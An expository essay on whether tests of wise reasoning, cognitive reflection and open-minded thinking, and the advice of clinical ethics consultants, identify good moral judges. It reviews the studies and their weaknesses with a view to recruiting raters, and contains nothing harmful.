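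Recent work suggests that the difference is smaller than the early experiments implied, and may not be universal. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese and American adults to recall a real conflict, either their own or a close friend's, and rate how useful each SWIS strategy would be. In two studies, Americans rated the strategies higher for a friend's conflict than for their own, by 0.16 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Chinese participants showed almost no difference (0.05 and 0.03). However, the first study does not establish a cultural contrast, because the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two countries. In a third study, Chinese adults showed the effect only after writing about an experience of awe, such as seeing a magnificent landscape.

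If people do reason better about others' troubles, raters start with an advantage, because they are judging someone else's problem, such as the daughter's with her dying father. They also have less to gain from distancing. When the students thought about a friend's problem, being told to think in the third person made no significant difference, though it helped somewhat in the experiment with older and younger adults.

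A rater may have no personal stake in a political question but still belong to a side. In *Boosting wisdom* (2012), Kross and Grossmann prompted people to take a distanced view of job prospects in a recession or of the consequences if their candidate lost the 2008 US presidential election. Distance increased intellectual humility and the recognition that circumstances change, and made people more willing to join a bipartisan group. But a later study of political issues in Australia, *A Heart and A Mind*, found little direct effect of distancing on wise reasoning. *A Heart and A Mind* suggests that distancing may work better when an issue concerns people directly. The study also used a different distancing technique from the 2012 experiments and asked people to predict how an issue would develop, and either difference might also explain the result.

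Age differences in wise reasoning also depend on whose conflict is being judged. Grossmann and others reported in *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010) that older adults reasoned more wisely than younger ones about conflicts between strangers or foreign groups. Grossmann and Kross found practically no correlation between age and wise reasoning when people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80 considered betrayals involving themselves or those close to them. Raters mostly judge strangers, so the 2010 result is closer to their work. It gives a developer some reason to include older raters, but comparing age groups at one moment cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation.

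### Keeping a diary in the third person

A prompt that works for one afternoon may have no effect a week later. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested whether the effects of regular practice last. For four weeks, 149 Canadian adults, most of them students, kept a diary of each day's most significant social event. Half wrote about themselves in the third person and half in the first. A week before and a week after the diary period, they came to a laboratory and wrote down their thoughts about a recent conflict. Two coders, who did not know which instruction each participant had received, scored the texts for humility, recognition of change, other people's perspectives, compromise and resolution of the conflict.

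Scores rose in the third-person group (r = 0.12) and stayed flat in the other, a significant difference in change (p = 0.007). But the two groups did not differ significantly after the training (p = 0.32), so the third-person group must have started slightly lower, and part of its gain closed that gap. Most texts throughout the study earned the lowest mark on most themes, and one passing mention of something like the other person's point of view was enough to move up a level. The median participant completed only eight training entries, because the programme skipped days without a suitable event.

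A one-week version with 406 online workers had better results. All three groups improved, including one that kept a diary without instructions about pronouns, but the third-person group improved most (r = 0.19, against 0.10 and 0.09) and scored higher than either of the others afterwards (both p = 0.045). Participants were tested only a day after their last diary entry. Grossmann and colleagues call the effects small to moderate and say that independent replication is needed before we can be confident in them. They leave open whether the training carries over to political conflicts or to decisions that aren't about relationships.

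The coders gave credit for the considerations a writer mentioned, regardless of what the writer decided. Two people who noted that a flatmate might have been tired could receive the same score, even if one decided to apologise and the other decided never to speak to him again.

### Cooperation is not always right either

Researchers sometimes treat cooperation as evidence that wise reasoning leads to good conduct. Brienza and colleagues cite *Wise deliberation sustains cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017) for a link between wise reasoning and cooperation in public goods games, in which players choose how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. These games are better evidence than a questionnaire because they measure what people do. But cooperation does not show good moral judgment in general, since members of a price-fixing cartel also cooperate.

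Thinking about oneself from a distance also doesn't always make people more generous. In the three experiments of *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest*, people decided how much of a small sum to keep. Those who thought about the decision in the third person kept 73.0%, compared with 67.8% for those who thought in the first person. Keeping more may have been rational, as the title suggests, but a developer who expected distancing to make raters kinder would have been wrong.

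### Is balance a virtue when one side is right?

An adviser in 1850 who felt equally warm towards slaveholders and abolitionists, and who looked for an arrangement acceptable to both, would have done well on most of the measures in these studies despite being wrong about slavery. The gap between two ratings also doesn't distinguish fairness from indifference, because it is zero whether someone rates both sides at 80 or both at 20. In the immigration experiment, the gap apparently narrowed partly because people felt less warm towards their own side.

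Brienza and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, asking whether it is sometimes wise to feel negative towards another group and whether wise reasoning could backfire, for instance in immediate physical danger. They answer that wise reasoners are balanced "yet not indifferent", because their attitudes tend to be moderately positive and can lead to action such as donating to help minorities. This last part of the defence is weak, because the evidence on donations is the indirect path described above.

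A better defence is to separate feelings about people from judgments about their claims. A gay man and his Christian neighbour can like each other even though he is certain that the Supreme Court was right about marriage and his neighbour is certain that it was wrong. The marriage study found that wise reasoners were warmer towards their opponents. This does not imply that they were less sure of their own position, and it gives us no reason to think that their position was more likely to be correct.

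Wise reasoning can also lead to a firm verdict. Suppose the daughter asks for advice about her brother's plan for the will. A wise adviser would consider what the father would say if he knew, admit not knowing the brother's reasons, and think about how the family will look back on this in ten years. The adviser would probably conclude that the father must hear the truth before he signs, and that the daughter should not bargain with her brother about it.

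This reply works better for some parts of wise reasoning than for others. Humility and attention to other people's perspectives help a person find out what matters in a case and are compatible with any conclusion, but a search for compromise already favours one kind of conclusion. The adviser who refuses to bargain would have to rate herself low on it.

A direct test would include both disputes in which one side is plainly wrong and disputes in which both sides have reasonable arguments. If wise reasoners judge well, they should be firm about the first kind and hesitate only over the second. The Honduran survey's question about violence against women comes closest to such a test, and people's humility scores hardly predicted their answers to it.

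## Do tests of open-mindedness and reflection pick out better moral judges?

Tests of reflection and open-mindedness have a record of predicting how well people do on questions with right answers, which measures of wise reasoning mostly lack. People who score well on these tests tend to gather more information, estimate more accurately and believe fewer conspiracy theories. They are also somewhat more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several. That willingness makes them better moral judges only if accepting such harm is right, and the tests give us no independent reason to think it is.

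### The bat, the ball and the open mind

Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in 2005. It consists of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then:

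x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem is that the ball costs five cents. Almost any adult can do this arithmetic, so a wrong answer suggests that the person didn't check. In *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) found that only 32% to 38% got it right in four samples of mostly American volunteers.

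Women do worse than men on the original puzzles, perhaps because all three involve arithmetic. Baron and colleagues therefore added verbal puzzles. In one, people are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and must say whether it follows that roses are flowers. It doesn't, because things other than flowers could also have petals, but people tend to say yes because they know the conclusion is true. Scores on the verbal puzzles did not differ by sex.

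Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise it. Jonathan Baron, who developed the idea, divides thinking into search, in which people look for possible answers, evidence and relevant goals, and inference, in which they weigh what they have found. Both can suffer from "myside bias", the tendency to strengthen whatever conclusion is already favored. Suppose the daughter of the dying father is inclined to keep quiet about the bankruptcy. Her search is biased if she consults only the aunt who is sure to agree. Her inference is biased if her father says he wants his affairs in order and she decides that he can't have meant it. An open-minded daughter might still keep quiet, but only after fairly considering the case for telling him.

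The questionnaire *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* has 11 statements, which people rate from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Some of them are:

- "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong."
- "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues."
- "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." (agreement lowers the score)
- "It is OK to ignore evidence against your established beliefs." (agreement lowers the score)

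Five of the 11 statements are reverse-scored, so someone who agreed completely with everything would score 6 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 35, close to the midpoint of 33. This makes the scale much less vulnerable to yes-saying than the SWIS. But according to its description, the scale measures beliefs about good thinking, not thinking itself. A person can sincerely believe that people should look for reasons why they might be wrong, but seldom do so.

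Scores on the two tests correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Baron and colleagues say the overlap is modest because the CRT mainly reflects how much people think, whereas open-mindedness also concerns the direction of their thinking.

### Where answers can be checked

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, tested whether open-minded people make better estimates. In the first of three studies, 183 people saw several dozen objects scattered on a screen for four seconds and had to say which type was most common. They also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. They could look again as often as they liked. On average, the ranges contained the total only 52% of the time, so people were overconfident. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) looked more often,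 picked the right type more often and gave ranges that more often contained the total. The effects were modest. AOT accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people looked, 3% in how accurately they picked the type and 8% in how often their ranges contained the total. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) did not significantly predict either measure of accuracy.

In the second study, the researchers set how often each of 220 people saw the objects, and AOT no longer predicted accuracy. Open-minded people had apparently done better in the first study because they looked more, not because they made better use of what they saw. Raters are usually closer to the second situation, since they compare finished replies. AOT may therefore matter more in someone who writes principles and can ask hospice nurses what dying people want to know. However, as Haran and colleagues point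 out, nobody in the second study had a prior opinion about the objects. Raters usually do have opinions about lying to the dying, so fair inference could matter more in their work than it did in the study.

In the third study, more information was not always an advantage. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season, and could request up to ten facts about each game. High AOT scorers requested more facts and did better on the six games that the stronger team won. In the four upsets, the facts pointed to the wrong team, so high scorers did slightly worse, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Haran and colleagues analysed the two kinds of game separately, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which games will be upsets. Their conclusion that AOT helps therefore depends on information being right more often than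 wrong.

Forecasting tournaments provide a tougher test, because entrants give probabilities for real political events that can be checked against what happens. Organisers commonly use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Higher CRT scores have predicted more accurate forecasts of this kind. Baron and colleagues also cite unpublished results in which people who did well on an untimed test of visual patterns, and people who took longer over it, forecast international events more accurately.

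People who score high on AOT also tend to believe fewer dubious claims. *A Novel Measure of Intuitive-Analytic Thinking Styles* (Newton, Feeney and Pennycook, 2021) reports that AOT scores correlated at −0.36 with belief in conspiracy theories and −0.25 with belief in the paranormal. AOT has also predicted the ability to tell true from false news about vaccination much better than the CRT did.

Such results partly depend on whom people trust. Stanovich's chapter *Trust and Contested Beliefs* (2025) observes that scepticism towards official explanations can lead people to reject well-supported conclusions, but can also protect them from government propaganda. Similarly, in the smaller case of the football study, the people who consulted the most evidence were also the most vulnerable when that evidence was misleading.

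### Do reflective people give utilitarian answers?

Most research on reflection and morality uses sacrificial dilemmas. In one, a nuclear reactor is about to melt down and kill many people in a nearby town. An inspector can stop it by releasing liquid nitrogen, which will kill an employee trapped beside the reactor. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, say he should release it. People who say he should not give what psychologists call a deontological answer, one based on a rule against acts such as killing an innocent person, even when breaking the rule would save more lives.

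The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that refusal comes from a fast emotional reaction and the utilitarian answer from slower reasoning that can override it. If so, a utilitarian answer, like "five cents", comes from overriding a first reaction, and people who do well on the CRT should give it more often. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) randomly assigned people to take the CRT before or after judging three dilemmas. Those who took it first gave more utilitarian answers, perhaps because the puzzles had made them more reflective. People who scored higher on the CRT also gave more utilitarian answers.

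Baron and colleagues looked for the same effects. In their first study, with different dilemmas, it made no difference whether people took an extended CRT before or after the moral questions. The correlation between the test and utilitarian answers came and went over four studies:

| Study | People | Dilemmas about numbers harmed | Dilemmas about breaking a rule | Agreement with utilitarian principles |
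|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.25 | not used | not used |
| 2 | 82 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 104 | not used | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 96 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With samples this small, chance could produce the spread in correlations for the dilemmas about numbers even if the true correlation were always about 0.15. The data are compatible with a real but weak link.

Baron and colleagues doubt that people who do well on reflection puzzles give more utilitarian answers because they override their intuitions. They wrote puzzles without a tempting wrong answer, and these predicted moral answers and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) about as well as the original puzzles did. The time people spent on the puzzles often predicted utilitarian answers too. Response times in the moral dilemmas also count against Greene's account. If a utilitarian answer requires the extra step of overriding an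 intuition, it should take longer than a refusal when a person is equally likely to give either. In earlier experiments by Baron's group, the two took about the same time.

Their own explanation is that people arrive at the experiment with settled views about morality and about thinking. In the fourth study, they asked whether morality comes from God and is beyond human reasoning. After correction for measurement error, this belief correlated at −0.82 with AOT and at −0.81 with agreement with utilitarian principles. If religious belief of this kind were the only reason that AOT and utilitarianism go together, they should correlate at:

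(−0.82) × (−0.81) = 0.66

The observed figure was 0.68. The match is striking, but 96 people answering questionnaires in one sitting cannot show what causes what.

Later work has supported the correlation between reflection and utilitarian answers better than it has supported the experimental findings. Gouiran and Cova (2024) list positive correlations between utilitarian answers and the CRT, logic puzzles, AOT and enjoyment of thinking. They consider this evidence more robust than experiments that try to make people reflect more, which may not succeed in doing so. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, which Greene's theory would not predict.

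### Concern for outcomes and concern about harm

In an ordinary dilemma, people must choose between saving more lives and refusing to do harm, so a single answer can't show how much they care about each. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, measured the two concerns separately with a method called process dissociation, which uses two versions of each dilemma. In one version, the harmful act does more good than harm, as when the inspector saves a town. In the other it does not, as when he would kill the employee only to save the company some money, so both concerns favour refusing.

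Let U be the strength of a person's concern for outcomes and D the strength of their concern about causing harm. The method assumes that people refuse in the second version if U guides them or, failing that, if D does. In the first version, only D can make them refuse:

refusals when harm does not pay = U + (1 − U) × D
refusals when harm pays = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Two invented people, Ana and Ben, show why this matters.

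| | Refuses when harm pays | Refuses when it does not | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 90% | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| Ben | 40% | 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |

Ana cares more than Ben about both outcomes and not causing harm, but they look equally utilitarian on ordinary dilemmas because both accept the harm 60% of the time.

In two studies, Byrd and Conway found that arithmetic tests such as the CRT predicted only concern for outcomes, while logic puzzles predicted both that concern and reluctance to harm. So people who reason carefully about whether a conclusion follows tend to resemble Ana, and their reluctance to harm is hard to dismiss as a failure to think. Conway told Medical Xpress (*Researchers advance the study of ethical decision-making*, 2019) that there are logical reasons to refuse to cause harm, because people may believe that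 rules serve a purpose and that freedom to break them could undermine society.

The difference between the two kinds of puzzle also raises the question of what the CRT measures. *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* criticises researchers for assuming that numerical ability plays no part in CRT results. People who are comfortable with numbers may simply pay more attention to how many will die.

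### Why a utilitarian answer is not a correct answer

Inferring good moral judgment from utilitarian answers requires assuming that those answers are better, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. Two dilemmas in Baron's studies show how much the scoring depends on this assumption. In one, a researcher can prevent a student's suicide by breaking a promise of anonymity, and few people would object to the utilitarian answer. In the other, a detective has proof that a man embezzled money, learns that the man has a few weeks to live, and can secretly destroy the evidence so that he dies at home. The utilitarian answer is again to break the rule. A thoughtful person would lose a point if she refused because the victims have a claim to the truth, or because detectives should not decide in private whom the law applies to.

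The same answer can also come from different motives. Patil and colleagues (2021) note that people may endorse a sacrifice because they deliberate more or because they are less averse to doing harm, and people with more antisocial traits do tend to give more utilitarian answers. But callousness is unlikely to explain the whole link between Cognitive Reflection Test scores and utilitarian answers. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, found that link both when people had to sacrifice themselves and when they had to sacrifice someone else.

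Some apparently utilitarian answers reflect a different moral view. Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, found that CRT scores predicted "moral minimalism", the view that the harmful act is permissible but not required. A minimalist would say that the inspector may release the nitrogen but doesn't have to, while a utilitarian would say that he must. Both would call the act acceptable, so researchers who ask only whether it is acceptable can't tell them apart.

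A defender of the tests could reply that careful thinkers make fewer mistakes on questions with known answers, so if they lean towards one moral view, that is some evidence for it. This argument has some force, but the correlation between careful thinking and moral views is weak, and it may reflect views people already held rather than reflection on the dilemmas. Skill at logic also correlates with both concern about harm and concern for outcomes.

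A developer who recruited raters by CRT score would probably get people who read carefully, unless the raters had looked up the answers or got them from an AI system. The developer might also unintentionally tilt the group slightly towards one moral theory.

### Are the questions fair to religious people?

Religious people score lower on AOT scales, and some of the difference may come from the wording. The College Fix, a news site about American universities, reports that the strength of the correlation "startled" Keith Stanovich, whose long questionnaire was the basis for Baron's short one, and his colleague Maggie Toplak. They re-examined their own questions in 2019. According to the blog post *Praiseworthy Wrongness* (Graph Paper Diaries, 2019), Stanovich realised that nobody in his laboratory was religious, and that the biggest differences came from questions about revising beliefs.

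*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) discusses one such statement, "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". An atheist may take "beliefs" to mean views on diets or tax policy, while a Catholic may think of her faith and disagree, even if she changes her mind about diets and taxes as readily as he does. The same problem affects Baron's explanation of utilitarian answers, because five of the eight AOT statements in his fourth study mention "beliefs". Part of the correlation of −0.82 may come from how people read that word.

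Researchers have since changed the questions. Stanovich and Toplak recommend a new 13-item scale. Baron's current version replaces "beliefs" with "conclusions" in some statements, though two still use "beliefs". In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) asked about "beliefs" in one study and "opinions" in two others.

Better wording will probably not remove the whole difference. Some believers think people should accept certain moral teachings without question, and a fair test of open-mindedness would record this. The objection also does not affect what AOT predicted about objects on a screen or football games, since these have nothing to do with God. But it does mean that a developer should not use the older questions to compare a priest with an atheist, or set one pass mark for both.

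### Do reflective people argue for their own side?

More thinking could make bias worse if people use it to defend what they already believe. To test this, Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), and told others that those who doubt it score higher. People tended to rate the CRT as a better test of open-mindedness when they were told their own side scored higher, and those with the highest CRT scores were the most likely to show this pattern. The pattern was not distinctive to conservatives.

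Kahan's explanation is that beliefs on divisive issues show loyalty to a group. A person's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends by disagreeing with her group, so a clever person has good reason to use her intelligence to hold on to the group's view. His later review, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, reports that the people who do best on tests of reasoning are also the most polarised about climate change and gun control.

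Other researchers have questioned both the finding and its interpretation, and attempts to repeat related experiments have had mixed results. Polarisation among high scorers doesn't prove that they reason in bad faith, because people who disagree about the facts should also disagree about new evidence. Someone with good grounds for accepting climate change has some reason to doubt a claim that those who reject it are more reflective, whatever her friends think. If reflective people have thought more about the issue and hold firmer views, they could react more strongly without any wish to protect their group.

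Another reply to Kahan's result draws on Baron's distinction between the amount and direction of thinking. The CRT rewards people for thinking longer, but someone can spend that time defending her own side. AOT is supposed to measure whether people search for and weigh evidence fairly, so Kahan's result does not count directly against it. However, Stanovich and Toplak describe a "paradox" that weakens this defence, in which AOT scales predict performance on many reasoning tasks but not the avoidance of myside thinking. A high score on either test is therefore poor assurance that a rater with strong views on abortion will judge two replies about it fairly.

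## How consistent and how useful is the advice of clinical ethicists?

Clinical ethicists give moral advice, often about decisions due within days. Patients, relatives or hospital staff who disagree about care can ask for an ethics consultation. In 1983, about 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016), an issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) estimates from a national survey that 86% of general hospitals had a consultation service by 2018. Developers have only weak evidence that clinical ethicists agree on hard cases or that their advice is good.

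### From request to recommendation

In *Process Matters* (2016), Lipman and Powell, two physicians who direct bioethics programmes in New York, use a fictional case to explain how a consultation should go. A riding accident five years ago deprived Mrs Ludford, 48, of oxygen and left her in a persistent vegetative state, in which patients may open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. She is now in intensive care after a suspected stroke. Everyone on the care team thinks she should receive comfort care only, but her husband and two adult children want the hospital to do everything it can to keep her alive, and threaten to sue if it doesn't.

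When a patient's doctors ask for an ethics consultation, the consultant uses the first conversation to find out what they are really asking, what they hope will come of it and who else has a stake in the decision. People who request a consultation sometimes want protection from a lawsuit or an ally against the family, and the consultant has to explain that the service offers neither.

The consultant then reads the medical record, talks to the nurses and the family, and visits Mrs Ludford, even though she can't speak. The consultant also listens to how people describe the dispute. The staff call life-prolonging treatment "aggressive" and talk as if the alternative were to stop caring for the patient, so the family understandably thinks the staff are giving up on her.

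Next, the consultant writes down the ethical question. It might be whether prolonging life is an appropriate goal for someone in Mrs Ludford's condition, or when staff may refuse a treatment the family demands. The answer depends heavily on the prognosis. If she is dying whatever anyone does, Lipman and Powell suggest that the team stop arguing about treatments and support the family. If she could return to her condition before the stroke, the team should ask what she would have considered a life worth living.

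The consultant usually brings the two sides together to look for an ethically justifiable plan that both can accept. She then records the question, the analysis and any recommendation in the patient's notes. In this case there is no meeting, because the family learns that some of the hospital's own physicians sit on the ethics committee and refuses to speak to anyone connected with it. Lipman and Powell would still coach the doctors, for instance by suggesting they ask Mr Ludford for stories about his wife. But they would not recommend for or against stopping treatment without the family's agreement, because they have heard only one side.

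This restraint is reasonable but not neutral, because the treatment may continue while the consultant makes no recommendation. Continued treatment is what the family wants and what the nurses call a "living death". The same restraint would be hard to keep up in rating work, where a rater who reads the daughter's message about her bankrupt father never hears from the father. A consultant with these habits would probably prefer a reply that asks what the father has said and who else knows, and might be reluctant to choose between two replies that each tell the daughter what to do.

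### Who gives the advice?

Few of the people who do ethics consultations in US hospitals are professional ethicists. Fox and colleagues sampled 600 US general hospitals, and 462 took part between 2017 and 2018. In the average service, 24% of those who had done consultations in the past year were physicians, 23% nurses, 11% social workers, 10% chaplains, 3% philosophers and 2% ethicists. About 8% had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. Another 40% had learned under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and 41% had taught themselves.

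More ethics education might help less than one would hope. *Ethics Education and Value Prioritization among Members of U.S. Hospital Ethics Committees* (2004) reviewed earlier research and found that studies had consistently failed to detect any significant effect of ethics education on the moral reasoning of medical professionals. The courses may have been poor or the tests insensitive, but in either case a diploma does little to guarantee good moral reasoning.

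The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities now awards consultants a certificate, the HEC-C, based on a multiple-choice exam about how to assess a request, analyse it and run a consultation. Such an exam can screen out people who don't know consent law or the field's accepted standards, but it can't measure whether a candidate would have won the trust of Mrs Ludford's husband or judged well after hearing him.

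Most consultants also get little practice. The median service handled three cases in a year, and 14% of services handled none. Fox and colleagues estimate that about 27,000 people carried out about 68,000 consultations nationally, or roughly 2.5 per person. Because four people typically work on a case, each may take part in up to about ten cases a year, which is still less than one a month. Experience is concentrated in big hospitals. The median was 32 cases a year in hospitals with at least 500 beds and one in those with fewer than 100.

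They get even less feedback. Only 19% of hospitals with an active service had a formal process for evaluating it, down from 28% in 2000. Of the hospitals that described their process, 8% mentioned surveying participants.

Consultants also do not always hear both sides. In 91% of hospitals they often or always talked one-to-one with clinical staff, compared with 70% for patients or relatives, and they often or always went to see the patient in only 63%. The American Medical Association's guidance *Ethics consultations* (2022) tells physicians who act as consultants to inform patients when someone else has requested a consultation and to seek the patient's agreement to take part. In the survey, only a quarter of services required notifying the patient or a representative beforehand, while 55% required notifying the attending physician. A group that mostly hears from staff could come to see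 cases as staff do, even if every member tries to be fair.

### Do consultants agree with one another?

The most direct evidence is old. A 1993 survey presented seven short cases to 154 people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation. About 62% of those who replied were ethics consultants. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up to that survey. Every case in the 1993 survey involved a patient in Mrs Ludford's condition, but the family's wishes and the contents of the patient's advance directive varied. An advance directive is a document that sets out a person's wishes for a time when they can no longer express them.

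Respondents largely agreed on only one of the seven cases. When the directive and the family both called for treatment to stop, 93% recommended stopping all of it. Their recommendations varied considerably on the other six. The patient's wishes mattered to them, but none of them followed the directive in every case.

Some of the disagreement may reflect reasonable differences about how much weight to give a family's wishes. Respondents' recommendations were also related to whether they would want life-prolonging treatment for themselves in that state, which is harder to defend because a consultant's own preference has no bearing on what Mrs Ludford would have wanted. This is a correlation, and people who value life in any condition might both want the treatment and recommend it for that reason. Even so, a patient who holds a different view has grounds for complaint.

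The survey probably overstates how much real advice varies. Respondents answered alone, on paper, from a short description, whereas a hospital team can discuss the case, check the record and ask the family what the patient was like. Law and professional guidance have also developed since 1993. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't use the guidelines of the time to decide who was right, because most were too equivocal.

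A much smaller study found disagreement in longer conversations too. Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, held in-depth interviews about one case of Alzheimer's disease with a physician and an ethicist from each of two countries, the United States and Japan. All four wanted the parties to reach a consensus, but their assessments and recommendations differed between the two countries. With only two people from each country, the study can't separate national differences from personal ones.

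Ethicists can also be tested on whether they agree about what good advice looks like. This is closer to what raters do, since a rater also scores a finished text. Users of the Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool (ECQAT) read the written record of a consultation and consider how well the consultants stated the ethical question, gathered information, analysed the case and supported their conclusion. They then give the record one of four grades, from poor to strong. In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (2018), Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues taught 28 ethics consultants to use the tool. In each of six online sessions, the consultants graded one or two records and discussed them with the teachers. The consultants' grades moved closer to those that experts had set in advance, but only a minority reached the target of matching the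 experts at least 80% of the time. They did better at telling acceptable records from unacceptable ones, and at recognising the very best and the very worst.

The profession had similar trouble when it tried to assess individual consultants. Fins, Kodish and colleagues, in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, report a trial run in which assessors scored portfolios of work from 23 consultants. A commentary on that trial, Bioethics Today's *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, gives the reliability between assessors as 43% on a four-point scale and 74% for a simple pass or fail. If these are raw rates of agreement, we can allow for chance in the way PABAK does, by assuming that guessers would use every score equally often:

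four-point scale: (0.43 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.24
pass or fail: (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48

The first figure is poor and the second is moderate. The commentary points out that the assessors' training was inconsistent, so better training might raise both figures. A developer would therefore do better to ask consultants whether a reply is acceptable before asking them to grade it on a finer scale.

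### Does a consultation help?

The best-known trial is by Schneiderman and colleagues (2003), at several US hospitals. According to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, they enrolled 551 critically ill patients and expected ethics consultation in conflicts over treatment to shorten hospital stays and time on life-sustaining treatment without raising mortality. The results were broadly as expected. Mortality did not differ between the groups, and among patients who died in hospital, those whose cases had gone to consultation spent fewer days there and fewer on a ventilator. In a later trial at one hospital, Andereck and colleagues (2014) brought in an ethicist for patients with long stays in intensive care without waiting for a conflict, and found no clear reduction of this kind. Consultation may help mainly when people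 already disagree, but chance or differences between hospitals could also explain the different results.

Even if the first result is right, shorter treatment does not by itself show that the consultants gave good advice. Fewer days on a ventilator are good for a dying patient who would not have wanted them, but a consultant who pressed every family to give up would also shorten treatment, perhaps by more. And if Mrs Ludford once told her husband that she wanted every day medicine could give her, the right recommendation might lengthen her treatment, which would have counted against the consultant in the trial. The trial also measured the benefit among patients who died, and nobody could be certain in advance which patients would die.

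Satisfaction doesn't prove that the advice was good either, because doctors will be pleased with a consultant who endorses their plan, and a family will be pleased with one who makes the hospital back down. It still matters as a sign that people felt heard, which can affect whether they accept advice they dislike.

*Measuring Quality in Ethics Consultation* (Bliss, Oppenlander and colleagues, 2016) lists four aspects of quality identified by the profession: "ethicality", satisfaction, resolution of the conflict, and education. Researchers can measure satisfaction with a questionnaire and count how many conflicts end. To score ethicality, somebody has to decide whether the outcome was morally acceptable, so the scorer faces the same question as the consultant. That may be why researchers know so little about ethicality. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*,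 complain of "an astonishing lack of evidence in the whole field", and Honan, Heesters and colleagues (2024), in *Key Insights and Priorities for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, were still setting priorities for how to evaluate consultation.

Consultants seem to offer a perspective that the people who consult them lack. *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* found that people who asked a consultation team for help based their judgments on the situation and on practical factors, while the team thought more critically about truthfulness. For example, a daughter might think only about how her father would take bad news, while the team might also consider whether he should be told the truth. A second opinion based on different reasons can be useful even when nobody can prove it right.

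### Should consultants say what they think is right?

Ethics consultants disagree about what their job is. Some think they should help the people entitled to decide reach their own decision, within limits set by law and widely shared ethical standards. This view is usually called ethics facilitation. Others think they are experts whom people consult for moral advice, and that they should give it.

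Suppose the daughter and her brother take their quarrel over the new will to a hospital ethics consultant. A consultant acting as a facilitator would rule out the brother's plan to keep the bankruptcy secret until the will is signed, because it deceives the father about a decision that is his to make. She would then help them settle when to tell him, who should do it and how much to say at first, and would accept any arrangement that respected his right to decide. A consultant acting as an expert adviser would also recommend a specific plan. She might say that the daughter should tell him alone tomorrow morning, and explain why that is better than waiting for the weekend.

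One argument for facilitation is that a hospital ethics consultant has no mandate to impose her view of a good death on the Ludfords. The AMA guidance calls consultants "advisors and educators rather than decision makers" and says that nobody should have to accept their recommendations. Consultants also disagreed widely in 1993, so it may be safer for them to help other people decide than to add one more opinion. Critics can answer that people ask for help because they don't know what to do, and that if the consultant holds back, the most powerful person in the room, who is seldom the patient, will usually get their way.

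Facilitators also have to make moral judgments, because somebody has to set limits on which options are acceptable. Lipman and Powell refuse to take sides on Mrs Ludford's treatment, but they insist that the duty to care for her and her family is not in question. Most readers will agree, but this is still a moral claim. The two views therefore differ less about whether consultants should make moral judgments than about how many options they should rule out.

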